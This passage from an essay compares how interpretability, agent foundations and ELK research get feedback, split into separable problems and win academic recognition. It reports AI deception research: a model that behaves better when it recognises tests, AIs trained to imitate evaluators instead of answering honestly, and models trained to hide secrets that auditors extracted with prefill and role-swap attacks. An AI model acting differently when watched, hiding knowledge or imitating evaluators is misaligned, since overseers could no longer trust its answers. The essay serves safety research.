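Other papers have identified similar limits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two, but misses any that respond to political leaders in general. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that inserting a component's contribution and removing it generally measure unrelated quantities. If several components each carry enough information to change the output, inserting any one of them will change it, but removing one may do nothing because the others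 remain. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real example of this kind of redundancy.

So a single patching result is less decisive than it looks. But Miller and colleagues found the problem by rerunning the original experiment with different settings, and anyone who doubts their conclusion can do the same.

### Fast feedback on the wrong target

Sparse autoencoders led to a mistake that wasted more effort. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations from a small number of features. Researchers can immediately measure how accurate the rebuilt activations are and how few features it needs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this research and found designs that scored better on these measures. The team wanted to know whether the features gave an interpretable description of what the network was computing, but by its own account it learned little about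 that in the first six months. The reconstruction error never came close to zero, and nobody knew what a lower error implied about how useful the features were.

The team then turned to detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. In results reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two kinds of *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the request harmful if the total is high enough. The other probe could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected it to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

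Both probes read from the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with public weights. The training set had 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as count the words. The main test used 3,850 requests from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that did not appear in training.

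| Probe | Requests like those in training | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Close to perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The numbers give the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. It scored up to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had discarded some information useful to the probe.

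The comparison slightly understated the autoencoder's usefulness, because its features had already helped improve the competing method. They revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, an accidental clue that any probe could have exploited. Smith and colleagues removed such clues before running the comparison. They couldn't tell why the autoencoder did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones.

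This result alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups were finding much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the autoencoders' results with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong simple method for comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

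Google DeepMind's team made autoencoders a lower priority, though it still uses them to look for things researchers hadn't anticipated. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

The team now recommends that each project have a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for a goal researchers cannot measure directly. In one of its examples, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers identified a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A single pair of contrasting prompts was enough to find the pattern, and autoencoders did no better. The goal was to be able to do this with future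 models, and Sonnet 4.5 was the best available stand-in.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. Researchers have to judge which proxies are relevant, and no experiment on today's models can fully check that judgement.

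The episode is some evidence that feedback affects what people work on, since a team changed course because of feedback. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says researchers need something that helps them "fail fast". The team suggests about two weeks for open-ended exploration, after which researchers should find a proxy task or move on. It usually prefers to wait for more capable models when the proxy tasks are very limited. A newcomer who followed this advice would probably not choose agent foundations.

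### Proofs and definitions in agent foundations

A proof gives the most decisive feedback possible and needs no computing power. But agent foundations researchers also face the difficulty of deciding which definitions to prove things about. Logical induction, the field's best-known result, is a good example of this difficulty.

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner could never be unsure about a distant digit of π, because the definition of π determines it. Real reasoners don't have time to work out every consequence, so they need sensible probabilities for claims they have not yet proved or refuted. MIRI's 2014 agenda included this problem under the name logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016).

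"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the probability the reasoner gives φ that day. A separate process gradually proves more sentences. A trader is a strategy, which a computer can run reasonably quickly (in polynomial time), for buying and selling shares. A trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits its prices.

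Many properties follow from this definition. For example, suppose the price of some sentence kept swinging forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so its total profit would grow without limit. The definition rules this out, so the price must eventually settle. (The full proof also has to deal with restrictions on how traders may place orders.)

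Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing an algorithm for one. They also proved that logical inductors learn to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of π is a 7, provided that no quick method predicts the digit better. Logical inductors also learn to estimate their own probabilities accurately, without the paradoxes that self-reference often causes.

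Anyone with enough training can check these proofs, and a single trader that exploited the algorithm would refute the main theorem. No patching experiment is that decisive. But the proofs apply only to what satisfies the definition. They cannot show that a good reasoner should satisfy it or that a real AI system does. The main guarantees concern what happens eventually, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. An agent must also choose actions, and *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant co-wrote later, still lists an open problem in which an agent takes five dollars when it could take ten.

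Researchers do get some feedback on their definitions. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, a definition of rational choice that makes an agent take the smaller sum is clearly wrong, and nobody needs an experiment to see it. Evidence that a definition is right is much harder to find. For logical induction, the best evidence is that a single criterion implies many properties that researchers had wanted for separate reasons. Computability theory had stronger evidence in the 1930s, when several people independently proposed definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent. Agent foundations has no comparable agreement about what an agent is.

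This kind of feedback is slow and takes a lot of experts' time. The proofs in *Logical Induction* run to many pages, and a newcomer who has proved a theorem about a badly chosen definition may need someone experienced to explain why the theorem doesn't matter. In interpretability, researchers can often learn that an idea is wrong from a failed experiment, without anyone else's help.

### ELK: builder and breaker

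ARC could not run experiments on the superhuman systems it was worried about, so it looked for a way to test ideas by argument. In the 2021 report on ELK, Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training an honest reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy still produces a dishonest reporter, and must specify what the AI represents internally and what the training would produce. The builder then revises the strategy or abandons it.

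In a short example, the builder proposes training the reporter on questions that people can answer. The breaker replies that training might produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the AI represents. The builder then suggests a penalty for complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker imagines an AI whose concepts are very different from human ones. Translating those concepts into human terms could take a more complicated program than imitating a person, and in that case the penalty would favour the simulator.

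A round like this can take minutes and requires no equipment. A single possible failure is enough to reject a strategy, because ARC wants one that works in the worst case. But the counterexample counts only if the breaker's world is possible. Nobody has observed an AI for which translating its concepts takes more work than imitating a person. Someone who finds such an AI implausible can reject the counterexample, and no experiment or proof is available to settle the disagreement.

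The method may lead researchers to reject a strategy that would have worked on every AI anyone ever builds. It may also lead them to keep a bad strategy because nobody thought of the world in which it fails, and two colleagues who share intuitions are likely to miss the same worlds. A mathematical counterexample is different because it only has to meet the theorem's stated conditions. ARC has since adopted a goal that it can score numerically. The goal is based on ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average output without running the network on many inputs.

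### An impossibility theorem for ELK

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) replaced the breaker's story with definitions and a proof. It represents the AI and its surroundings as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. The diagram has separate kinds of node for facts about the world, the AI's decisions and the reward. The arrows into a decision show what the AI can observe when making it.

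One of their examples is an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. Let Y be the truth about the code, D the AI's answer, and E the judgement of a human engineer who evaluates it. The developers cannot always observe Y, so they base the reward U on the engineer's judgement:

U = 1 if D = E, and U = 0 otherwise.

A *truthful* answer matches Y. An *honest* answer is the one that the AI itself considers most probable. If o is what the AI observes and Pr_A gives its own probabilities, the answer y is honest when

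Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. A football referee who relies on a 99% accurate linesman is honest but not truthful when the linesman is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the difference disappears for an AI that is sufficiently capable and well informed. It is therefore natural to hope that rewarding true answers would produce an honest AI.

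They then prove two negative results. The first assumes that the engineer makes mistakes during training and that the AI can learn to predict them. The AI is rewarded for agreeing with the engineer, so every AI that maximises this reward will repeat the mistakes, even when it knows the correct answer.

The second result, which gives the paper its title, assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes during training. Let S be the set of situations that the developers can use for training, and suppose the engineer is wrong in at least one situation outside S, perhaps because the code contains a very subtle bug. The proof compares two goals that an AI might acquire:

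- Goal 1 is to give the answer that is most likely to be true.
- Goal 2 is to give the answer that the engineer would give.

The engineer is right in every situation in S, so the same answers achieve both goals, and an AI with goal 2 performs perfectly in training. But when it meets the subtle bug, it calls the code correct because the engineer would. Friedl and colleagues call this AI an *evaluation simulator*, a general version of ARC's human simulator. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between AIs that perform equally well on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

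Several assumptions make the problem easier than the one ARC posed. The AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the AI is never wrong about what it observes. The breaker's counterexample relied on foreign concepts that had to be translated, and there are none here. This makes the negative result stronger, because it shows that honesty can fail even when translation is not a problem.

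The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce any AI that performs well enough. An evaluation simulator performs well enough, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent "with certainty", but the theorem supports this only for strategies that are indifferent in their sense. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and they might favour honest ones, but a method still counts as indifferent if the developers don't know what it favours. The theorem therefore limits what developers can guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce an evaluation simulator.

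There are four ways to escape the conclusion:

1. Developers could improve the evaluator until it is never wrong about anything they might ask. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. They doubt that better instruments will ever make every fact of interest observable.
2. Researchers could show that a training method favours honest AIs over evaluation simulators.
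3. Developers could base feedback on the AI's internal computation as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for this. Access to the internals is not enough by itself, since ARC's reporter already reads them and can still learn to imitate people. Researchers would need to tell how the AI arrives at its answers.
4. Developers could accept a high probability of honesty instead of certainty.

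### Whether decisive feedback is impossible in principle

The theorem concerns the feedback that an AI receives during training, so it does not rule out decisive feedback for researchers working on ELK. A researcher wants to know whether the training method worked, and can know things that the evaluator doesn't.

This makes experiments possible on existing models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, describes a method in which developers train a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it how good each one is, and then ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. A researcher could test this method by planting a subtle bug in some code and using an engineer who cannot find it as the evaluator. If the trained model repeats the engineer's mistake although it has the information to detect the bug, the method has failed, and researchers don't need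 to debate whether the case is plausible.

A success would be harder to interpret. It would show that the model was not just imitating that engineer, but the model might still be imitating a better-informed person, such as the researcher who planted the bug. Testing answers can therefore refute an ELK method, but it cannot confirm that the method works on the questions ELK is about, which are those whose answers nobody knows.

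The same limit applies to interpretability researchers when they make claims about systems that do not exist yet. They face it less often because they mostly study what a present-day model is computing, and they can usually check their answer by changing the model and running it again.

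## Splitting a problem into pieces that one person can solve

Fast feedback does little for a newcomer who cannot find a problem small enough to start on. A separable problem is a piece of a larger problem that someone can solve without solving the rest, and that still counts towards the whole. To qualify, a piece has to pass three tests:

- Independence: one person or a small team can solve it without waiting for anyone to solve the other pieces.
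- Accessibility: someone new can learn enough to start on it within weeks or months.
- Contribution: its solution brings the larger goal closer.

A field can probably grow for some time if its problems are accessible and can be worked on independently, because newcomers can finish and publish projects whether or not the results combine into progress on the larger problem. But growth without that progress wouldn't do much for safety.

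### A list of 200 problems

By 2022, interpretability had enough separable problems for Neel Nanda to publish a catalogue of them, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He sorted the problems into nine categories, such as toy language models, training dynamics and image models, and graded them by difficulty.

| Grade | Nanda's rough estimate for a newcomer who knows the basics | Example |
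|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks | How does a small network find the larger of two numbers? |
| B | Several weeks or more | How does a small transformer add five-digit numbers? |
| C | Two or three months, as an intern's project | How do networks memorise random data? |

Grade D was for ambitious ideas that still needed a lot of planning. A volunteer, Jay Bailey, copied the problems into a shared table with columns for existing work, who was working on each problem and whether they wanted help. The *Mechanistic interpretability quickstart guide*, written for hackathon participants, tells them to expect some progress on any grade A problem and perhaps on a grade B one. The organisers of ARENA, a training course, set even smaller problems in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*.

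In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, partly because it predates sparse autoencoders. By then, newcomers had been able to choose starting points from it for a year and a half.

### What a newcomer could do in a month

Five-digit addition is a good example because a newcomer solved much of it. Philip Quirke had worked as a software architect, developer and business analyst, according to his profile at FAR.AI, a research organisation. He took up the problem at a hackathon, though he got it from Nanda's earlier research on modular addition, not the list. His entry, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), proposed a hypothesis and experiments to test it. He hadn't run any of them, and explained that he was short of time and knew little about analysing neural networks.

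Later that year he ran experiments with Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, and they published the results as *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023). The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Someone who already knew the basics could probably do the central part of this work in about a month:

1. In the first week, train the model. It has one layer and three attention heads, and it must write the answer from left to right, starting with the largest digit. There are 10 billion possible questions and the model sees about 1.8 million of them, so it can't succeed by memorising. Quirke and Barez used a single modest graphics processor through an online notebook, and each experiment took a few minutes.
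2. In the second week, work out what any method of addition has to do. It must add the two digits in each column, notice when a column produces a carry, and notice when a column adds up to exactly 9, because such a column passes on any carry it receives. Then plot the model's errors separately for questions that need each of these steps. Quirke and Barez found that the model learned to add digits before it learned to use carries.
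3. In the third week, disable parts of the model by replacing their activations with averages. Only 6 of the 18 positions in the text turned out to matter. On questions without carries, disabling the third attention head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The third head must therefore be the one that adds the digits.
4. In the fourth week, write down the algorithm, find a sum that it should get wrong, and test the model on it.

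The algorithm that Quirke and Barez found uses three facts to compute a digit in the middle of the answer: the sum of the digits in that column, whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to 9, and whether the column after that produces a carry. This is enough for 45 + 55. The hundreds column is empty, the tens add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, so the model writes a 1 in the hundreds column and gets 100.

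The algorithm fails on 445 + 555. To write the 1 in the thousands column, the model has to detect a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens and the hundreds. The algorithm checks only the two columns to the right, so it misses the units and gives a 0 instead of a 1. Quirke and Barez predicted this kind of failure from their analysis and then confirmed that the model had a high loss on such sums.

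They didn't work out how the model calculates the leading digits, and they inferred the step that combines the three facts without testing it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) extended the work to 46 small models of two or three layers, trained on data with many more long carries. Many of these models were over 99.999% accurate, and experiments supported an exact algorithm for both operations.

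Addition clearly passes the tests of independence and accessibility. Researchers could study it without first explaining how a model understands English, and a former software architect could contribute within a year. This research contributed to later work on addition, but it is much less certain whether it helped people understand the models they worry about.

### Whether interpretability's pieces add up

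In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, 29 authors from about 18 organisations, organised their review of open problems around the field's usual steps of decomposition, description and validation. These steps depend on each other, because an accurate description of a badly chosen part is little use. If researchers are dividing networks up wrongly, many small results that assume the division may have to be redone. The central problem of interpretability is therefore harder to split into independent pieces than the 2022 list suggests.

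Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a stronger criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that the pieces have not added up to understanding and probably never will, for two main reasons.

One problem is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation must therefore leave out most of the unusual cases, and the danger is often in those cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking each molecule.

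The other reason is the field's record. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Pictures of what individual neurons detect looked convincing, but many neurons also responded to unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders then did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests.

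Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Saliency maps belong mostly to older research that tried to explain a model's individual decisions, not to find mechanisms. The commentary recommends representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once, but Hendrycks has worked on that approach himself. The argument about size counts against explaining a model completely, but not against a partial explanation that answers a particular question. In the addition model, a short explanation led researchers to an unusual case they might otherwise have missed, although that model is tiny.

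Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answered sceptics in general a few months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He replies to the objection about complexity that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't really answer the argument about size, since a deterministic system can still have no short description.

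His examples of usefulness are more persuasive. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for analysing image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue earlier patterns in a text, led to improvements in state space models, a different family of language models. Work on what transformers learn about word position helped engineers build models that can read much longer texts. In each case, someone solved a small piece and other people built on it.

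Potts concedes, however, that he has no success story for safety. He discusses the version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions and, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible.

Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, published after Potts wrote, comes closer to a success, but it needed only a pair of contrasting prompts and made little use of the circuits found over years of earlier work. Hendrycks and Hiscott have so far been closer to right about the goal that motivated all three programmes. Interpretability's separate pieces of work have together produced better tools and some better models, but not an understanding of any large model as a whole.

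If so, interpretability cannot have grown because it contributed to safety. It probably grew because newcomers could finish a piece of work and get credit for it, and because employers and conferences valued that work for its own sake.

### Why agent foundations is harder to divide

*Embedded Agency* also divides its subject into pieces. Demski and Garrabrant describe four problems for an embedded agent like Emmy:

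- Decision theory asks how she should choose when her choice, and her predictions about it, are part of that world.
- Embedded world-models asks how she can represent a world that is larger than she is and contains her.
- Robust delegation asks how she can create a more capable successor that will still pursue her goals.
- Subsystem alignment asks how she can prevent her own parts from working against each other.

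These four topics are hard to study separately, because someone who starts on robust delegation soon needs results from elsewhere. Suppose Emmy wants to build a successor that is better at reasoning than she is. She can't predict each of its actions, because that would require reasoning as well as it does. She could instead require it to prove that an action is safe before taking it. To rely on this rule, she must be able to prove, for each action A, that if a proof of A's safety exists, then A is safe.

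Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble with the five and ten dollars, makes this impossible if Emmy and the successor use the same consistent axioms. By the theorem, if she can prove that sentence about an action, she can also prove that the action is safe. So if she could prove it for every action, she could prove every action safe, including ones that would kill her. She could give the successor weaker axioms than her own, but the successor would then have to give its own successor even weaker ones.

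One natural solution is for Emmy to trust the successor's reasoning with high probability, without proof. That requires a theory of probability for logical claims, which is part of the problem of embedded world-models. Logical induction provided one in 2016, and Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs in a certain sense. But Emmy must still decide whether to build the successor, which requires comparing what would happen if she did with what would happen if she didn't. No theory does this satisfactorily for an agent that can reason about its own choice, so solving delegation now depends on progress in decision theory.

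"Logical Induction" also shows that the subject can be divided to some extent. The paper solved a well-defined problem without first settling how agents should make decisions, so the problem passes the test of independence. It fails the test of accessibility for most people, because solving it required a strong command of logic and probability theory. The result removed an obstacle from several problems but did not complete any of the four parts, so its contribution is hard to judge.

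Interpretability researchers can combine separate results more easily than agent foundations researchers can, however difficult the individual problems are. Two people who study different attention heads in GPT-2 small don't have to agree about what an attention head is for, because the network already determines how the heads fit together, and anyone can check by running it. In agent foundations, only definitions connect a result about delegation to one about decision theory, so the results may not fit together if the researchers define an agent differently. Agreed definitions could in principle remove this disadvantage.

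### Why the worst-case version of ELK gives no partial credit

The original ELK problem does quite well on independence and accessibility. A person can read the story about the diamond in an afternoon and propose a training strategy without waiting for anyone else's result. ARC held a public contest in early 2022 and awarded prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received (*ELK prize results*, 2022), but none of the proposals solved the problem.

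ELK fails on contribution because of the standard that ARC set. As an invented example, suppose there are ten possible worlds that differ in how an AI represents what it knows, and a strategy scores 1 point for each world in which it produces an honest reporter and 0 for the others.

| Strategy | Worlds in which it works | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
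| C | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1 |

B scores much better than A on average, but the two are equal on the worst score, which is the one ARC used. A researcher who gets from A to B has made no progress by that standard, since one surviving counterexample is enough to defeat either. In the real problem nobody can list all the worlds, so a researcher who reaches C may not know it.

Combining partial solutions doesn't necessarily help. If two strategies fail in different worlds, people could train a reporter with each and reject any plan that either reporter flags. But the breaker would then only have to find one world in which both reporters give the wrong answer. Partial solutions do get informal credit, because a proposal that forces the breaker to invent a new kind of counterexample teaches people something about the problem, and ARC was willing to pay for such proposals. But that credit is much less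 definite than a higher score on a test that other people use.

The price of ARC's standard was a problem in which nearly all progress looks like failure. (ARC later found a way to divide its work into pieces that it could hand to outside academics, but only after it had changed its goal.)

### What happened when researchers relaxed the standard

Other researchers studied the easier question of how often they could recover what existing language models know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method uses no human labels, so it can't learn to reproduce labelers' mistakes.

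They took questions with two possible answers and wrote each question out twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the model's activations for both versions and subtracted the average for each kind of ending, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe to turn the activations into probabilities that the two versions were true, p(yes) and p(no). The training minimised

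[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The right-hand term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. If the probe gives both versions 0.5, the total is 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

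The method's weakness is that other things besides truth have this structure. A person who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation, so a probe that reported human opinion would also get a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. They also added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the method often recovered Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This experiment produced a simple form of ARC's human simulator in a real model.

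In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. When a model gave a wrong answer, they therefore knew the correct answer it could have given. They trained probes on the models' activations for the "Alice" questions and tested them on the "Bob" questions. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between the model's untruthful and truthful answers, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than those used to train the probe.

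That test resembles the original ELK problem in that it moves from easy cases to hard ones. A score of 75% is a failure by ARC's standard, but in machine learning it counts as a result, and someone else can try to reach 80%.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers next trained models that hide what they know. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, May 2025) describes a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The researchers could recover the word by clever questioning and by inspecting the model's activations.

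In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues expanded this into a test with three kinds of secret (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*). They trained each model to use its secret but deny knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. It was always given the kind of secret to look for.

| Secret | How the model acquires it | The auditor's task | Best simple attacks when someone asks for the secret directly |
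|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | From 300 conversations in which it gives hints | Name the word in one guess | Largely ineffective |
| An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | From the prompt, written in a code called Base64 | Describe the instruction in five guesses | Over 90% success |
| The user's gender | From 500 questions with answers that fit only one gender | Choose between two options | Over 90% success |

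The best attacks used only the model's text, not its internals. In one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. In another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that training has taught the model to keep secrets only when it writes as an assistant. These attacks did badly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, and they worked better when the auditor also asked for the word in another language.

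Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from the model's activations, using sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what the model would output if it stopped computing at an earlier layer. On ordinary requests, this information raised the auditor's success rate in most cases. It helped less when someone asked for the secret directly, since a model can refuse such a question without its activations representing the secret.

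An earlier draft reported much better results from the activations for the model with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues discovered that training on only the secret had biased the model's activations towards it, which made the word unrealistically easy to find. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation, and most of the advantage disappeared. The May result may have had the same flaw. A secret that a model acquires over months of ordinary training could be harder to find than any of these secrets.

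These experiments pass all three tests about as well as interpretability's problems do. Cywiński and Ryd did the work in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and the group released its models and code. The experiments' contribution to ELK is limited because the researchers chose the secrets and could check every guess. People could also put these secrets into words, whereas the hard case in ELK concerns knowledge that people may have no way to express.

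Work of this kind has continued in 2026 with *MechELK*, which combines interpretability tools in three stages. These locate a piece of knowledge in the activations, test whether it affects the output, and then elicit it without changing the weights. The paper reports that the method identifies hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive. Independent researchers would need to confirm this, and the figure means little without the false-alarm rate, because a method that claimed to find hidden knowledge in every case would score 100%.

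### Whether ELK stayed small or changed its name

The testable part of ELK grew, but mostly as part of other fields. One group's papers show the change of name. Its May 2025 paper has "eliciting latent knowledge" in the title. Its October paper calls the problem "eliciting secret knowledge", presents the work as a contribution to *alignment auditing* (checking models for hidden goals), and does not cite ARC's 2021 report. That paper's senior authors include interpretability researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A count of ELK researchers based on what people call their work would miss all of them.

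The gap between interpretability and ELK is partly a matter of labels, because some people counted as interpretability researchers are working on a question that ARC posed. Work on the worst-case problem has stayed small. The experiments have mainly shown that simple versions of that problem occur in real models, but they have not solved it or made solving it unnecessary.

More generally, these fields are hard to compare because once someone finds a way to test part of a conceptual problem, experimental researchers take that part over and usually give it the name of their own field. The conceptual field is left with whatever nobody can test yet, so it tends to look small and unproductive even when it has supplied the questions. A funder who judges ELK by the number of people who still use the name will underestimate its influence.

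## Legibility to machine learning academia

Legibility is how well outsiders can recognise and judge a field's results. Besides funders, these outsiders include reviewers, who decide which papers appear at conferences, and hiring committees, which decide who can stay in research. Most reviewers and committee members have no special interest in AI safety.

A doctoral student in machine learning has about five years to build a record. She needs a publishable unit, a result she can state and support in roughly nine pages. Reviewers must be able to tell whether the result is correct and new without months of study. She also needs baselines, existing methods to compare hers with, because a score of 80% means little if nobody knows what a simple method scores. The result has to help her get a job, so people outside her specialty must be able to see its value.

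A student of interpretability can now publish work that reviewers know how to check. Quirke and Barez's analysis of addition, for example, fit into one conference paper, and a reviewer could compare the proposed algorithm with the model's errors. A student of agent foundations can publish a theorem, but a reviewer who follows the proof may not see why the definitions matter, and there is rarely a benchmark score to beat. Publishing on the original ELK problem is harder still, because nearly every proposal has a counterexample.

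A field can have quick feedback and still be illegible to machine learning academia. For example, a round of ARC's builder-and-breaker game may satisfy two colleagues within an hour but not convince a reviewer.

### Two communities that studied the same models

Another research community had already trained some of the reviewers that mechanistic interpretability needed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that studied the insides of language models separately for several years. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP). By 2016 its members were publishing studies of the linguistic structure that neural networks learn, though many of them struggled to find an audience. In 2018 they started the BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. ACL's main conference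 added an interpretability track in 2020. From then on, students in this community could submit papers to a track whose reviewers did similar work.

The younger group began in computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. At ICML 2020, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Researchers mostly interpreted image classifiers with saliency maps, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps. His approach was new in computer vision, but when his group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers in that field already had similar goals and methods.

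NLP researchers and the newcomers to interpretability knew little about each other. Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They had often entered the field because of arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment opposed publishing altogether, because they thought the results might help companies build more dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers didn't know this research existed.

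When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing its methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. In a small example of the confusion, Nanda's popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

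The older community had also learned that high scores from its probes showed very little. Its researchers had trained many probes to find linguistic information in a network's activations, and the probes often scored well. But when several teams replaced what the network had learned with random numbers, many probing methods appeared to find even more information. The younger community later learned much the same lesson from sparse autoencoders.

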